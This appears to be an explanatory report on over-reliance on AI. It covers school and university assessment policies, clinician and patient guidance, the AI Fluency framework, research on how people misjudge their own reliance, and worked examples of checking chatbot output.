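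To address this problem, the University of Sydney has divided its assessments into two kinds since 2025. *Secure* assessments, such as supervised exams, oral exams and practical tests, establish what a student can do, and staff can control whether students use AI in them. *Open* assessments, such as essays written at home, are mainly for learning, including learning to work with AI. Students may use AI in these assessments, and teachers advise them on how to use it well.

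Sydney reasons that a university should not make rules it cannot enforce. A ban on AI in take-home essays puts honest students at a disadvantage, and detection software is a poor basis for punishment. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, a leading detector flagged 6.6% of the text written by students who were not allowed to use AI. Some of those students may have cheated, but some of the flags were probably false. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a study of how well AI handles university coursework, similarly recommends supervised exams for courses that test factual knowledge and advises designers of unsupervised assessments to assume students will use AI.

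The weight given to each kind of assessment greatly affects whether a student can pass a course by relying on AI. Suppose a take-home project is worth 60% of a course and a supervised exam 40%. A student who scores 95% on the project with AI and 30% on the exam gets 69% overall, a comfortable pass. A university can prevent this by requiring students to pass the exam too.

Supervised assessment has drawbacks. A timed exam cannot test whether someone can carry out a three-month project, and it may disadvantage students who think well but slowly. An oral exam can test understanding of a long project, but giving 300 students 15 minutes each takes 75 hours. Universities can reduce this work by supervising a few assessments across a degree instead of one or two in every course, but they would then take longer to notice that a student had fallen behind.

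The division should make marks more trustworthy, but it does not guarantee that students learn from the open tasks. A student can still have AI write an open essay and discover only at the exam that they have learned nothing. A short supervised question about each essay would reveal the problem earlier. To find out whether the policy improves learning, Sydney would have to compare its students' unaided work with that of similar students under another system, because a change in marks could reflect the different assessments.

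### New Zealand's report on schools

ERO collected its evidence in the first school term of 2026. It received almost 4,000 survey responses, from 1,587 students, 859 teachers, 472 school leaders and 889 parents and other family members. It also interviewed 129 people and visited eight schools. The survey covered English-medium state and state-integrated schools with pupils in Year 5 (aged about nine) and above.

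| Said AI was harming students' critical thinking | Share |
|---|---|
| Secondary teachers | 72% |
| Primary teachers | 41% |
| All teachers | 57% |
| Parents and family | 34% |
| Students | 21% |

These figures measure opinions, and ERO did not test critical thinking, so the report cannot establish that it has declined. Teachers may notice a change that students miss, as the Turkish pupils missed theirs, but teachers who are tired of AI-written homework may also blame AI for older problems. But almost half of the teachers (46%) said AI was helping students to learn independently, while 24% said it was doing the opposite.

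Students who used AI to check their work or generate ideas were more than twice as likely as other students to say it had improved their critical thinking. These uses may be better, or more thoughtful students may choose them. One teacher told ERO that struggling students were the most inclined to go straight to AI for an answer. If that is common, the students who most need practice are missing out on it.

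About three-quarters of schools had no planned approach to AI, and only a third of leaders said their school had a policy on students' use of it for learning. Two in five secondary students admitted using AI in assessments in ways they knew they should not. Fifty-six percent of secondary teachers said AI had increased the time they spent checking that work was the student's own.

One large urban girls' school took a planned approach to AI, starting with a survey of how staff and students already used it. A member of staff then designed training for teachers at three levels, and the school created four lessons for Year 9 pupils on judging AI output and recognising bias. Staff and students may use only approved tools. Students need a teacher's permission to use AI in class and must explain how it will help them learn. They may not use AI in assessments unless a teacher allows it, and teachers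 ask to see their notes and drafts. Teachers may use AI to draft feedback but must not rely on it to decide grades.

Staff told ERO that they felt more confident and that students now asked for advice about acceptable use. These results are worthwhile, but they come from interviews at a school that had a wealthy intake and someone to lead the work. The school could learn more by giving students a short unaided task at the start and end of each year and comparing the results with those from before the policy.

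### Younger pupils

The argument for restricting AI is strongest for young children, because they are still learning to read, write and calculate. A University of Minnesota report warned in October 2026 that generative AI could disrupt memory and critical thinking, especially in younger students, according to MPR News' *University of Minnesota report warns student AI use poses 'severe' threat* (2026). The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, concluded that the risks of AI in schools currently outweigh the benefits. One student told its researchers, "It's easy. You don't need to (use) your brain," according to Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). Young children may also be worse at noticing when a chatbot is wrong or when they have not understood it. In the Chinese study, losses were especially large among junior students, although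 the youngest were already in grade 7.

Supporters of early access reply that children will live and work with AI. In *AI in schools* (Yanes, 2026), some Long Island educators made this argument when asked about the Brookings report. Children also use AI whatever their school decides. NZCER's *Generative artificial intelligence in Aotearoa New Zealand primary schools* found that pupils used it more outside school than in it, and that most were unsure of their school's rules. Some chatted with it "like a friend". If a school never discusses AI, its pupils have to work out AI's faults on their own.

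There is also some evidence that AI can help young children learn. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites a study in which primary pupils got better at word problems with a chatbot that adapted its support to each child, but rightly cautions against generalising from one study. Schwartz (2026), in *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most*, sees some promise in purpose-built tutors but argues that general-purpose chatbots are harming learning now.

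There is a stronger case for teaching children about AI than for giving each of them a chatbot. A teacher can put a chatbot's answer on the board, ask the class to find the mistake and explain why the answer sounded so confident, while pupils continue to do their own reading and arithmetic. Primary schools could then allow individual use for specific purposes, with a teacher present and a later test without AI. A blanket ban would be a mistake for some pupils. A child who cannot read a science text because of dyslexia may learn more science if AI reads it aloud, provided the child still practises reading separately.

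## Guidance for individuals

Pupils set their own rules for using AI at home, even if their school decides how they use it in class. Patients who paste test results into a chatbot also set their own rules, as do nurses whose hospital introduces a tool with ten minutes of training. All of them can ask how well the tool works, decide what to use it for, and check important answers elsewhere.

Personal rules are weaker than good design because people have to remember them and make an effort to follow them every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. In pilots of the programming trial described earlier, some developers used AI when they were supposed to work without it.

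People can make a rule easier to keep by turning it into a default. They might save an instruction that tells a chatbot to quote the passage behind every factual claim, or leave their phone in another room while they practise. But users cannot learn a tool's error rate by following a personal rule, or check a summary against the original letter if the software does not display it. Personal rules therefore work best when users can see the evidence and have time to read it.

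### Questions for clinicians and patients

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, acknowledges that clinicians often receive new AI tools with little explanation. It suggests that they ask six questions:

1. How accurate is the tool, according to documented tests?
2. Has anyone evaluated its effect on patients' outcomes?
3. Has anyone validated it on diverse populations?
4. Is it less accurate for some groups of patients?
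5. Does it tend to invent things or make biased predictions?
6. In which unusual situations is it less reliable?

The aim is to know what to expect from the tool, which does not require technical expertise. If nobody can answer the questions, AHRQ advises clinicians to proceed cautiously, watch the output closely, and share what they notice with colleagues and hospital leaders. A clinician could also try the tool on 20 old cases with known outcomes, which would expose a very poor tool but not a rare error.

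All six questions are about the tool. A clinician should also ask how often people who use the tool catch its mistakes. Usually nobody has measured this, which is a reason not to count on a quick review to catch them.

AHRQ tells patients that symptom checkers and chatbots may be a starting point for understanding their health, but advises them to consult a health professional before making a decision based only on AI. Patients can ask their clinician whether AI summarised a visit or produced a recommendation, how the clinician checks such output, and what risks the tool has. They should speak up if anything in a summary or treatment plan looks wrong.

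Patients can easily catch some errors. The London man whose record said he had diabetes knew that he did not, and anyone can notice that a summary leaves out the illness that took them to hospital. They are much less likely to notice a wrong dose of an unfamiliar drug. AHRQ also warns that clinicians may not know how well a tool performs, so a patient who asks may not get a useful answer. The advice is sensible, but AHRQ cites no trial showing that it reduces errors.

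### The AI Fluency framework

Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork developed a more general framework for personal use. Dakan and Feller (2025), in *The AI Fluency Framework*, describe four skills:

- *Delegation*: setting goals and deciding whether, when and how to use AI.
- *Description*: explaining those goals well enough to get useful output.
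- *Discernment*: judging accurately how useful the output is.
- *Diligence*: taking responsibility for what one does with AI and how.

Dakan and Feller produced free courses on the framework with Anthropic and with support from Ireland's Higher Education Authority. The University of Texas at Austin uses the framework, according to the university's *The AI Fluency Framework*.

Poor delegation and poor discernment can both lead to over-reliance, and good description does not prevent it. For example, someone can write a detailed prompt asking AI for an essay they were supposed to learn from writing themselves.

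Researchers have used the framework to measure behaviour, but they have not shown that learning it makes people rely on AI more appropriately. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of fluency in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week. It covered only 11 of the framework's 24 behaviours because the others, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat. When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. They may have trusted work that looked finished, or tested it elsewhere.

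Users who refined Claude's first response also showed about twice as many other signs of fluency as those who did not. Anthropic therefore recommends asking follow-up questions and pushing back, although it notes that the finding is only a correlation. More conversation can also carry risk. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that models persuaded people much more often in conversation than with a one-line hint. The researchers had told the models which answer to argue for. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, but they may also defend a wrong answer well.

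Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) draws on interviews conducted by an AI with 129 people who had registered for the company's courses. About half described checking output against something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. The most common obstacle was lack of expertise in the subject, not lack of time. Most interviewees were experienced users, and their accounts do not show whether the courses had helped. Anthropic is still planning the intervention studies that could test its advice.

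### How well people judge their own reliance

People who set their own rules for using AI also have to notice when they break them. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week for examples of how they used it. The respondents reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples (59%). They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were more confident in their own ability.

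This could mean that trust in AI makes people think less, or that people trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought. The survey also relied on people's memory of their own thinking, so it may have missed times when they accepted an answer without noticing that they had not considered it.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared what people said about AI with how it affected them. They showed 278 Americans four products from Amazon and asked how likely they would be to buy each one for a friend. Participants first saw the product's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and a set of actual reviews, in either order. They gave a new rating after each step and finally ranked the sources by helpfulness.

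In 67% of cases, people ranked the source that had changed their rating more, either the AI summary or the reviews, as the more helpful one. In 28%, the summary had more influence but people ranked the reviews as more helpful, while the reverse happened in only 5%. Many people therefore seem not to notice how much AI affects them. However, this analysis was exploratory, and someone can know that a summary influenced them and still consider it unhelpful. There was also no correct opinion of the products, so the experiment shows unrecognised reliance but not necessarily over-reliance.

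Other studies also find that people misjudge how well they perform with AI and how they use it. In an experiment described by WBUR (2026), people who used AI to answer 20 logic questions from a law-school admission test scored about three points higher than people without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four. Users who knew more about AI overestimated themselves more, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared 52 people's answers with their chat histories and found that only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of AI use.

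Some people notice their reliance on AI. One software engineering student in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) felt ashamed of relying on AI instead of their own knowledge. People can also use AI too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to use AI advice too little. In *Offloading Score* (2026), two programmers who made little use of an AI tool said they would have used it more if they had known what it could do.

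People can judge an AI's accuracy more reliably from a record of its answers than from their impression of it. Someone could pick 30 factual answers at random from a month of chats and check them. If all 30 are right, the error rate for such questions is probably below about 10%, by the rule of three. If several are wrong, the person can see whether they acted on them.

### A short routine

The following routine combines the advice in this and earlier sections. Nobody seems to have tested it as a whole, and the evidence for its steps varies.

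| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what you need from the task | Reasonable advice |
| 2. Form a view first where it matters | Experiments, though people may also reject more good advice |
| 3. Check in proportion to the stakes | Reasonable advice, with indirect experimental support |
| 4. Use a source independent of the AI | Experiments in which people received the right answer automatically |
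| 5. Sometimes work without AI | Reasonable advice |

The first step is to decide whether the aim is to finish a product, understand the subject or get practice, and whether AI will help with that. People often overestimate how much time AI saves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people expected a chatbot to save 56 seconds on short tasks, but it saved about 8. On the easiest tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, people with the chatbot took ten seconds longer than those without it, largely because they had to type or paste a prompt. Another group, which had just done two tasks with AI, chose it for 45% of the next tasks, compared with 28% for people who had worked alone, so the habit can start within minutes. AI may still save a lot of time on longer work, and it makes sense to retry tasks that an older model did badly.

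The second step is supported by the trials described earlier, in which people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Wang and colleagues also found that AI summaries influenced people much more when shown before the customer reviews than after. Someone who lacks the time or knowledge to form a full view can read part of the original before consulting the AI.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for the third step. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, which the AI nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 17% of the questions and got 28% right. With AI available, people declined only 1% and got 10% right, yet average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When each answer could win or lose them ten cents,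 people consulted the AI slightly less often and got 17% right, which was still worse than people without AI. It therefore seems wise to decide how much checking a task needs before seeing a confident answer, and to keep "I don't know yet" as an option.

Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence for the fourth step. Students discussed difficult questions with an AI that had been consistently right or consistently wrong. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation accepted the AI's position 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Without that feedback, the wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time, about as often as the right one. People learn little about an AI's accuracy from watching it closely unless they find out whether it was right. In ordinary life they have to look for the answer themselves, and the experiment did not test how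 well that works.

Most of the evidence for the fifth step concerns the harm it is meant to prevent. MIT News reports a study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts for a month became worse at detecting misinformation without it. The study does not show that an occasional day without AI would have preserved the skill, or how many such days a person needs.

### A patient with a test result

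A patient sees in an online record that their eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, is 58. The result is flagged because it is below 60. The patient reads in a chatbot's reply that values from 45 to 59 correspond to stage 3a chronic kidney disease. That is the right range, but doctors normally diagnose the disease only if a problem lasts at least three months. A single result doesn't show whether this one has, so the patient would need to give the chatbot earlier results.

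The patient needs to understand the number and prepare for an appointment, and AI can help with both. Before asking AI, they could write down their earlier results, their medicines and what worries them. They probably cannot form a medical opinion, so "I don't know whether this matters" is a good first view.

If the patient only wants to know what eGFR means, checking a health service's website is enough. They should speak to a clinician before stopping a medicine or cancelling an appointment because of the explanation. The clinician and earlier results are independent sources, whereas a second chatbot's answer may contain the same mistake. If the explanation came from the clinic, the patient can ask whether AI wrote it and who reviewed it. Someone with severe symptoms should seek care straight away, regardless of the chatbot's answer. The fifth step hardly matters here because the patient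 is not training to interpret blood tests.

### A researcher searching the literature

A researcher wants to know whether night shifts raise blood pressure. She needs a reasonably complete set of studies and an accurate account of the important ones. Before using AI, she writes down which studies would count and lists ten relevant papers she already knows. She leaves the ten papers out of her prompt so she can check whether the AI finds them.

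Suppose the AI finds seven of the ten. Its true success rate on such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, so she should not treat the search as complete. The papers she knew are probably well known, and the AI may do worse on obscure ones. She therefore runs her own search in a bibliographic database and follows the references in the best papers. The AI may still find useful studies that her keywords missed, so it is worth using both.

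She looks up every reference because LLMs sometimes invent them. At a minute each, 60 references take an hour. She then spends 20 minutes on each of the eight papers her argument depends on, reading the methods and results to see whether they support the AI's summary. That takes another two hours and 40 minutes, but a wrong claim in one of these papers could undermine the whole review. She reads two or three of them before seeing any AI summary. She also drafts her main argument without AI so that she can explain and defend it.

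### A student preparing for an exam

A student has a chemistry exam in three weeks, where he will have to solve problems without AI. A correct answer from a chatbot is of little use unless it helps him solve the next problem himself. He can ask the chatbot to explain a topic, write practice questions or find the mistake in his working.

The student attempts each problem before asking the AI for help, and asks for a hint before a full solution. If he needs the solution, he reads it, closes it, and solves a similar problem alone. AHRQ describes the *generation effect*, which means that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it. The trials of AI-assisted practice described earlier also suggest that students can score well in practice and still be poorly prepared for the exam.

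A mistake in one practice question matters little, but misunderstanding a method could lose the student marks throughout the exam. He therefore checks the chatbot's methods against the textbook and uses official mark schemes for past papers. If the chatbot and the textbook disagree, he asks his teacher.

Once a week, a student who revises with a chatbot does a past paper without AI or notes and predicts his score before marking it. If he expects 16 out of 20 and gets 11, he has learned he is overconfident, and he can see which topics to study. He should do the first paper straight away, while there is still time to change how he uses the chatbot.
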